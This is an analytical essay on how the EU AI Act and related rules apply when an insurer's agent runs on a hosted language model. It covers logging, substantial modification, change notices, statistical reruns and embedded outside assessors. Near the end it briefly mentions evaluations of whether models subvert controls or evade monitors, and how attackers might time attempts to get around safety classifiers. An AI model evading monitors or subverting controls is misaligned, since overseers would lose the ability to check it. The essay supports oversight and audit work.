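Buying an agent looks better for accountability than building one, because the company that can change the model also has to assess the change. An insurer that builds its own agent has more control over the prompt and the records, but it becomes legally responsible for a system whose most important part it can't inspect.

### Records and how long to keep them

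The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the system's provider and deployer.

The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the logs must provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

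The health insurer therefore has a good deal of freedom in what it logs. Because the logs have to help identify substantial modifications, there is a strong argument that they should contain the model name returned with each response and the version of the insurer's own prompt. The argument that Article 12 requires the complete request and reply is weaker, although those entries would do the most to explain the quote of 90 euros.

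activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the retention rule for system providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives nearly the same rule for deployers. Each company must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months from the quote ends on 12 September 2028, so an applicant who complained on 20 September might find that the insurer had already deleted the log. The applicant could argue that six months is too short for a system that sets premiums people pay for years. Other laws can also change the period, particularly data protection law. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that those rules require, which may mean keeping them longer.

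A more serious gap comes from the words "under their control". The model provider's routing records could show whether a request went to the wrong server. If the insurer builds its own agent, it does not control these records. Article 19 does not require the model provider to keep them either, because the model provider is not the system provider. If the insurer buys the agent from the model provider, that company must keep the logs that the agent generates automatically, but it could argue that its routing records belong to its general service and are not logs of the agent.

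A retention policy is not enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have one but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs. An insurer could test both with little effort by picking an old quote at random every month and asking an employee to find its complete record.

### When a change is a substantial modification

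Before a high-risk system goes into use, the system provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets system providers do this themselves for every use in Annex III except biometrics, so no outside body would examine the health agent. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using the system.

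artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes the Act's definition. A change made after the system is on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The system provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters its intended purpose.

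The definition covers any kind of change, so it can include changes to parts of the served system that a snapshot name does not hold constant. The duty has not taken effect yet, so the answers in this table are predictions.

| Change to the health agent | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The insurer also uses the agent to price life insurance, which it had not planned | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
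| The provider points an alias to a new snapshot, and the agent's risk assessments become less accurate | Probably, if the loss of accuracy affects compliance |
| The insurer moves to a new snapshot under a procedure described in its assessment | Probably not |
| A fault sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers for three weeks | Unclear, because few quotes are affected and nobody intended the change |
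| New serving software rounds numbers differently, but tests find no effect on quotes | Probably not |

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, makes the last answer less certain. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, whereas the definition requires that the change does affect it. If authorities followed the recital closely, routine maintenance of a provider's servers could require thousands of deployers to reassess their systems. Authorities are more likely to ask whether the change affected the system's results, in which case the insurer needs tests from before and after the change.

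### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43, the provider of a system that continues to learn after it goes into service can avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the system provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Most hosted models do not fit this rule well. Recital 128 describes learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, but moving to a new snapshot is the provider's decision, which the insurer usually can't determine in advance. The insurer would do better to rely on the general definition, which excludes any change the insurer foresaw or planned in its assessment.

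The rule for learning systems refers to predetermined changes in performance as well as in the system, which suggests that the insurer's plan needs more than a sentence stating that the provider may update the model at any time. If that sentence were enough, the rule on substantial modification would have almost no effect on hosted models. A more credible plan would commit the insurer to testing each new snapshot on 1,000 stored applications and adopting it only if no more than 20 moved to a different price band.

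Such a plan works only if the insurer controls when the new snapshot takes effect. An insurer that pins a snapshot can run the tests on the new one before switching. If it uses an alias instead, the new model may already have quoted premiums to hundreds of people before the tests begin.

### Finding out that something has changed

The insurer can't reassess a system after a change it doesn't know about. The Omnibus strengthened Article 25, the part of the Act that deals most directly with this problem. Under the revised article, a system provider must have a written agreement with any company that supplies it with an AI model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus also allows fines for breaking this rule. The rule takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties, so companies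 have until 2 December 2027 to agree terms for systems like the health agent.

Article 25 does not mention silent changes, but the agreement should arguably require notice of changes that matter, because the insurer can't fully comply with its duty to reassess its system unless it learns about them. The provider could reply that the article bases the help it must give on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and that companies do not usually announce changes to their serving software. This reply is weak because what companies usually do is not the same as what they know how to do, and Replicate's content hashes show that exact version identifiers are possible.

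Under the rule, the insurer would still need the agreement to define which changes the provider must announce, because notices about every new configuration would be as useless as alerts about every new OpenAI fingerprint code. The agreement could require notice of any change that shifts the results of an agreed set of tests by more than a stated amount.

Article 25 also covers a company that turns someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to set health premiums. That company becomes the system's provider. The original provider must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many companies will probably put that in their terms.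 The rule on agreements with model suppliers has no such exception, although it exempts companies that publish tools and components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence.

The insurer can also look for changes itself. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch under a written plan. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans, so each company can design its own. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems start. In its plan, the insurer could commit to running 50 stored applications through the agent ten times every Monday. By September 2028 it would have 500 answers from the week of the disputed quote, the kind of baseline missing in the storm claim.

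Deployers have to monitor too. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system may pose a risk must stop using it and inform the system provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. An insurer that bought its pricing agent would have to report strange quotes to the model's provider, but Article 26 gives it no right to be told about a change that caused them. Financial institutions that follow their own sector's rules on internal governance count as meeting the general monitoring duty.

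### Explanations for applicants and regulators

Article 26 requires the insurer to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. The notice doesn't have to identify the model or give the reasons for a premium, so the applicant who was quoted 90 euros would need another provision or law to get an explanation of the 20-euro difference. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so applicants keep any rights to information they have under that law.

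The insurer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those people could handle the applicant's complaint. The duty does not require a person to read every quote before the insurer sends it.

Regulators can demand much more than applicants can. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. The Office can order the company to explain its system, provide access to it, and keep all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy records and question staff. A company that ignores a binding request for information risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

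These powers were not among the postponed parts of the Act, but they would not help with the storm claim, because the insurer built that agent on another company's model and a national authority would supervise it. In the health example, if the insurer had bought the pricing agent, the AI Office would supervise the agent's provider and a national authority would supervise the insurer as deployer. If the insurer had built the agent, a national authority would supervise the agent and the Commission would supervise the general-purpose model it runs on. An inquiry into one silent change could therefore involve two regulators.

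The log could also be deleted before the AI Office decides whether to act. When a national authority asks it to look into a system, the AI Office has up to four months to announce its decision. Suppose the applicant had complained in June 2028 and the national authority had passed the case on at the end of that month. The answer might not have come until the end of October, seven weeks after the minimum retention period for the March log ran out. The national authority should therefore immediately ask the company to preserve its records.

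The applicant might also suspect discrimination. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises it, which can request them from the provider or the deployer. This power would be useful if the insurer had stored its weekly tests. If it had kept only the two quotes, the equality body could see that they differed, but not whether the agent tended to charge one group more.

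### Outsourced models at US banks

Banks have long had to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that they misuse it. In the United States, the main text was guidance from 2011. Three federal regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. They were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve Board, and the FDIC, which insures deposits. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the replacement.

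The new guidance on how banks develop, test, validate and monitor models excludes generative AI and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Its section on products from outside vendors, which includes how to validate them, seems relevant to other hosted models.

The guidance applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. Han's simple credit model, which had no randomness, fits that description. If a bank replaced it with an agent running on a hosted language model, the exclusion would leave the new model outside the guidance, even though its decisions would be harder to repeat and explain. If the agent used the old credit model as one of its tools, the guidance would cover the score but not the agent's decision about what to do with it.

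The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and the regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the guidance applies to all FDIC-supervised institutions, so a small bank with unusually complex models might also find it relevant.

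The regulators announced they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so they may fill the gap later. In the meantime, a bank that wants to follow the spirit of the guidance could validate a hosted model on its own cases before using it and again whenever the provider announces a change. The guidance would not apply to the storm claim, which concerns a European insurer.

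### No duty to repeat an output exactly

The duties discussed above differ in what they would give an investigator. The last column assumes that the insurer built the health agent itself.

| Duty | Who bears it | In force in December 2026? | What it adds to the health-premium dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events and keep the logs | System provider and deployer | No | A dated record of the quote, if the complaint comes in time |
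| Reassess after a substantial modification | System provider | No | Test results for the changed system |
| Agree in writing on information about the model | System provider and model supplier | No | Notice of changes, if the agreement requires it |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved | Deployer | No | A reason to ask questions |
| Explain a system to the AI Office | Companies that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Nothing, because a national authority supervises the insurer |
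| Manage model risk under the US guidance | Banks, without enforcement | Yes, but not for generative AI | Nothing |
| Reproduce the original output exactly | Nobody under these texts | No | Nothing |

Article 12 requires traceability, but this probably doesn't imply a duty to reproduce outputs. The article prescribes log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, and those entries don't include the model's version or settings, which anyone would need to repeat a result. Traceability here seems closer to reconstructing what happened than to rerunning the system exactly.

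Article 43 requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified, but it does not require anyone to keep the earlier version. The insurer could comply fully after a change in June 2028 and still be unable to run the system that produced the March quote.

A system that gives very different answers to identical applications might still break the law. The European Parliament and Council list "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor accuracy among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address. If the agent quoted anything from 70 to 90 euros for the same application, a regulator could question whether it was fit to set premiums. The insurer would need to show how much the quotes varied and what it had done to limit the variation, which it could not do by repeating the one quote of 90 euros.

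## Which further requirements are workable

The legal duties closest to the insurer's problem start in December 2027 and do not cover the storm claim. Auditors, regulators and large customers could ask for more. Whether a requirement is workable depends on who holds the information, what compliance would cost, what the requirement would have revealed in the documented incidents, and how easily a company could evade it.

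### Exact reproduction of outputs

A regulator could require a provider to be able to reproduce the March answer word for word. The provider would have to keep the same type of chip and run slower, deterministic software for every request that someone might later dispute.

If the old answers had been kept, a mismatch would have pointed to many of the faults described earlier, but it would not have shown which answer was right. A provider could also easily evade the requirement by storing every reply and returning the stored copy when an auditor asks for a rerun, so that the auditor sees a perfect match. Exact reproduction is too burdensome for what it reveals to be a general duty on shared services. It makes more sense for a deployer that runs an open model on its own machines.

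### Fixed snapshots, notice and an overlap period

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, includes calling a model by an alias. It advises developers to use an identifier that always refers to the same version, record it with each run and switch versions only through a controlled process. It also recommends pinning to ensure reproducibility, but this overstates what pinning can do, since a dated snapshot would have helped in only one of the ten incidents compared earlier.

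Unlike notice alone, an overlap period, in which the old and new snapshots both accept requests, lets the insurer send the same stored claims to both and compare the verdicts. Three months seems enough to run the tests and adjust a prompt. The provider bears the cost of reserving chips for a model that fewer and fewer customers use, but it could charge the customers who need the extra time. The notice period should be in the contract, since a provider can rewrite its documentation at any time.

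Providers can fairly object that urgent safety fixes cannot wait for a notice period. When Grok was praising Hitler, nobody would have wanted xAI to give 60 days' notice before changing its instructions. Urgency doesn't justify keeping the change secret, though. A provider could apply the fix immediately, publish a dated notice within three days and explain later why it was urgent. The explanation is needed because a provider could otherwise call any change urgent.

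### An identifier for the whole served configuration

The provider could compute a hash from everything it controls in the served system, including its system prompt, classifiers and serving software, and return the hash with each response. Replicate already does this for the packages it hosts, so it shouldn't take much work, though larger services have more parts to track.

A two-part identifier would be more useful than OpenAI's fingerprint, which varied constantly without predicting whether answers would match. The first part would be a release number that changes when the provider deliberately alters something or its tests find a shift in answers. The second would be a code for the exact build and type of server. The insurer could compare the release numbers from March and September, and use the build code to ask about a particular response.

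A hash does not disclose the weights, so the provider's secrets are safe. A better objection is that someone trying to get around a safety classifier could watch the code and learn the minute a new version went live. To prevent this, the provider could encrypt the classifier's part differently in each response, so that only an auditor could tell when it changed.

A dishonest provider could leave a layer out of the hash or return a false code. An auditor could pick twenty old responses and ask for the files that match their codes, but only a proof of inference or trusted hardware could show that those files ran. *AEX* (2026) proposes a simpler addition to existing APIs, in which the provider signs a receipt that ties each request to its response. If the response included the configuration code, neither the insurer nor the provider could later alter it without detection.

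### Dated change logs that include prompts and serving software

A log would list the date and time of each change, the layer affected and any measured effect on answers. Providers evidently have much of this information, since Anthropic's postmortems give the exact day of most of the changes that caused its faults.

| Incident | What a configuration identifier would have shown | What a change log would have shown |
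|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A new code from 24 April | A new model, with no warning of flattery |
| Claude, misrouted requests | An unexpected code on each affected response, if every server reported its own | The traffic change of 29 August |
| Claude, dropped tokens | A new code after engineers rewrote the sampling code | The rewrite, described as a fix |
| Grok, May 2025 | A new code, if software computed it from the prompt in use | Nothing, if employees wrote the log by hand |
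| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Nothing, unless the code covered the agent program | A planned saving on idle sessions |

Engineers log what they mean to do, so the fault itself would rarely have appeared in their log. The log would still have shortened the search for it. If the log had been public, some of Claude's users might have linked their complaints to the traffic change of 29 August 2025 before Anthropic did.

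The easiest way to evade the demand is to write "general improvements" every week. Software could generate the entries from each deployment, which would also catch unauthorized changes by employees.

Detailed entries about safety filters could help attackers, so the public entry for a new classifier might give only the date and how refusals of ordinary requests changed. The provider could give the rest to an auditor immediately and publish it after 90 days. If it also published a hash of the full entry on the first day, the auditor could check that nobody had rewritten the entry in the meantime.

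### Old weights and configurations for supervised reruns

With a retained system, the investigator could measure how the March agent usually decided this claim. Providers object that old models are costly to keep. Storing a 240-gigabyte model costs about 58 euros a year, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Leading closed models are probably larger, but their providers could easily afford even a hundred times that sum. Keeping chips ready, and old serving software working on them, costs far more. A provider could avoid most of that cost by loading an old system only for disputes and handling several disputes in one session.

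The weights could stay secret throughout:

1. The insurer gives an auditor the saved March request.
2. The provider loads the March system on isolated machines, and the auditor checks its hash against the code in the March response.
3. The auditor sends the request several hundred times.
4. Only the number of each verdict leaves the room.

Some providers already keep old weights, but a provider could satisfy a loosely worded duty by keeping the weights and discarding the rest of the system. The duty should therefore also cover prompts, classifiers, settings and serving software, and last as long as customers can complain. The original chips may no longer exist by then, so the parties would have to accept a small difference in the verdict rate. Retained weights could also be stolen, which is a reason to store them offline.

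### Statistical reruns with an agreed tolerance

A deployer can rerun stored cases without seeing the provider's secrets. The parties have to agree in advance how much change they will tolerate, because otherwise each could choose a limit that suited it after seeing the results.

Suppose that in February the insurer and the provider choose a valid storm claim close to the threshold. They run it 2,000 times, and the agent rejects it 12% of the time. With that many runs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. They agree that they want to detect a rise to 20%. Every week from then on, the insurer runs the claim 200 times with its original documents and raises an alarm if it gets 33 or more rejections. If the true rejection rate is *p*, the probability of an alarm is

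$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{k=33}^{200} \binom{200}{k} p^k (1-p)^{200-k}$$

| True rejection rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 12% (unchanged) | 3.6% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 31% | Almost 100% |

The test therefore has a 9% chance of missing a rise to 20% in a given week. It also raises about two false alarms a year. If the insurer ran a second batch of 200 after every alarm and acted only when both batches failed, it would expect a false alarm about once in 14 years, but its chance of catching a rise to 20% in a given week would fall from 91% to 83%.

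Smaller shifts need many more runs. With a false-alarm rate *α* and a miss rate *β*, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the agreed rate, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the rate the parties want to detect, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution (1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 1.282 for a 10% miss rate). Detecting a rise from 12% to 20% takes about 170 runs, a rise to 16% about 630, and a rise to 14% about 2,400. At an invented price of 5 cents a run, the weekly test of 200 costs 10 euros.

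These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the insurer sent all 200 in one conversation, the router might send them all to the same server, so the insurer should use separate conversations and spread them over the week. Even then, the test would have missed Anthropic's routing fault for most of August 2025. If 0.8% of requests had gone to the wrong servers and all of those had ended in rejection, the rejection rate would have risen only from 12% to 12.7%.

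One overall rate can also hide a change. Suppose rejections of storm claims rise from 12% to 31% while rejections of water-leak claims fall from 31% to 12%. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall rate doesn't change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers write down what they require of a hosted model, test each category of risk separately and adopt an update only if every category stays within its limit. In an exploratory trial, this approach exposed declines that the averages had hidden. The paper lists choosing thresholds and the cost of testing among the open problems.

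Zhu and Zhang's observer model failed both of its tests. They calculate that a pilot of about a thousand requests, 2% of the number they eventually sent, would have shown that neither pass mark could be met. They recommend setting the limit only after measuring how much an unchanged service normally varies and then simulating how often a proposed test would give the wrong result. A regulator that just required 99% of reruns to match would fail many services that had not changed.

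The insurer could cheat by choosing claims that the agent never gets wrong, or by repeating a failed test until it passes, so an auditor should choose the claims and see every run. The 12% figure describes the system only as it was in February. Rejecting a valid claim 12% of the time may be unacceptable even if the rate is steady.

### The ICML proposal for research papers

Researchers face a similar problem when they publish results obtained from a hosted model. A position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, argues that the conference should require a "drift-audit artifact" from papers whose main claims materially rely on such models. The artifact has three parts:

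- a small set of probes that check properties which should stay the same, such as the format of a reply, the tool the model calls or the requests it refuses
- a machine-readable record of where the results came from
- a script that anyone can run later, at a limited cost, to detect and describe changes in behaviour

The scope is sensible, because a paper that used a chatbot to tidy its grammar would not need an artifact. The paper also asks providers for version numbers that track behaviour and for machine-readable change logs, but authors could supply the artifact without these. The paper predicts that the rule would make replications more stable and help researchers work out sooner why a result no longer reproduces. A conference could test both predictions by comparing papers with and without artifacts.

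The insurer could borrow the idea, using probes to check, for example, that every reply contains a verdict, that the agent looks up the weather before giving one, and that the model does not refuse ordinary claims. A format probe would have detected the extra marks GPT-4 was putting around its code in June 2023. It would not detect a rise in the rejection rate from 12% to 31%, because each rejection would still be in the right format. The insurer could run these probes at little expense to supplement its count of verdicts.

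### Whether outside assessors can see changes to the served system

Giving outsiders confidential access would answer many objections about secrecy, and two leading providers began doing this in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team works in Anthropic's offices and has much the same tools as the company's own risk assessors.

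METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto their publication. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and decides which material falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

An assessor with such access can correct a company's public account. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two and said Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In September 2025, an assessor with similar access to routing records could have pointed out that misrouting, which Anthropic's first notice said affected a "small percentage"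 of requests, had reached 16% in the worst hour.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". The published plans leave little room for questions about the public service.

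| Assessor | Subject | Does it reach changes to the public service? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Possibly, if METR chooses to look |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and a planned test of monitoring | Not in the published plan |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Not in the published plan |
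| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not in the published plan |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Not in the published plan |

The conditions are also tighter at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, may ask for non-public information to be redacted, and bars publication of results about models it uses only internally. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI declined, and the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

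Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, involving six people for four months. Under a condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned an unannounced change to the router, Apollo could not report it on that basis alone, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

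In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the programme's narrow scope and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

If assessors did examine the served system, the main dispute would probably be over what to redact. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that what the companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Numerical precision and routing rules are likely examples of this overlap. The parties could agree beforehand that the date of a change, the layer it affected and its measured effect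 can always be published, while the engineering details may stay secret.

Outside access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses. The risk is lower when assessors work on the provider's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI.

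### Different demands for different uses

Imposing all these requirements on every product would be wasteful. A supermarket's recipe chatbot can give a different answer each day without harming anyone, but a claims agent that does the same can cost a customer thousands of euros.

| Demand | Recipe chatbot | Claims or credit agent | Safety evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | No | Only if the deployer runs the model itself | Useful for selected tests |
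| Fixed snapshot and overlap | Optional | Yes | Yes, for the version tested |
| Configuration identifier | Model name is enough | Yes | Yes, linking the tested and served systems |
| Change log | Public summary | Public entries, with details for auditors | Full log, in confidence |
| Retained system | No | For as long as customers can complain | For as long as anyone relies on the results |
| Statistical reruns | Occasional probes | Weekly, with an agreed tolerance | After each relevant change, with tests for rare behaviour |

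For the claims agent, I would put the identifier, the change log and the weekly reruns first.

The insurer can start the reruns immediately without anyone's permission. It needs the provider's cooperation to get the identifier and the log, so a small insurer would probably depend on a regulator or larger customers to obtain them.

A tolerance test built for verdicts is of little use in a safety evaluation, which looks for behaviour that may be very rare, such as helping with a weapon or evading a monitor. If a model misbehaves in none of 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. On a service with a million similar requests a day, that would mean thousands of failures daily. Evaluators therefore need prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. They also need access to the safeguards as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary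 for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on these controls as on the model itself. If a provider replaces a classifier after the evaluation, the published result may no longer hold, even though the weights are the same. Such a change should therefore trigger a new test, even when customers see no difference in ordinary answers.
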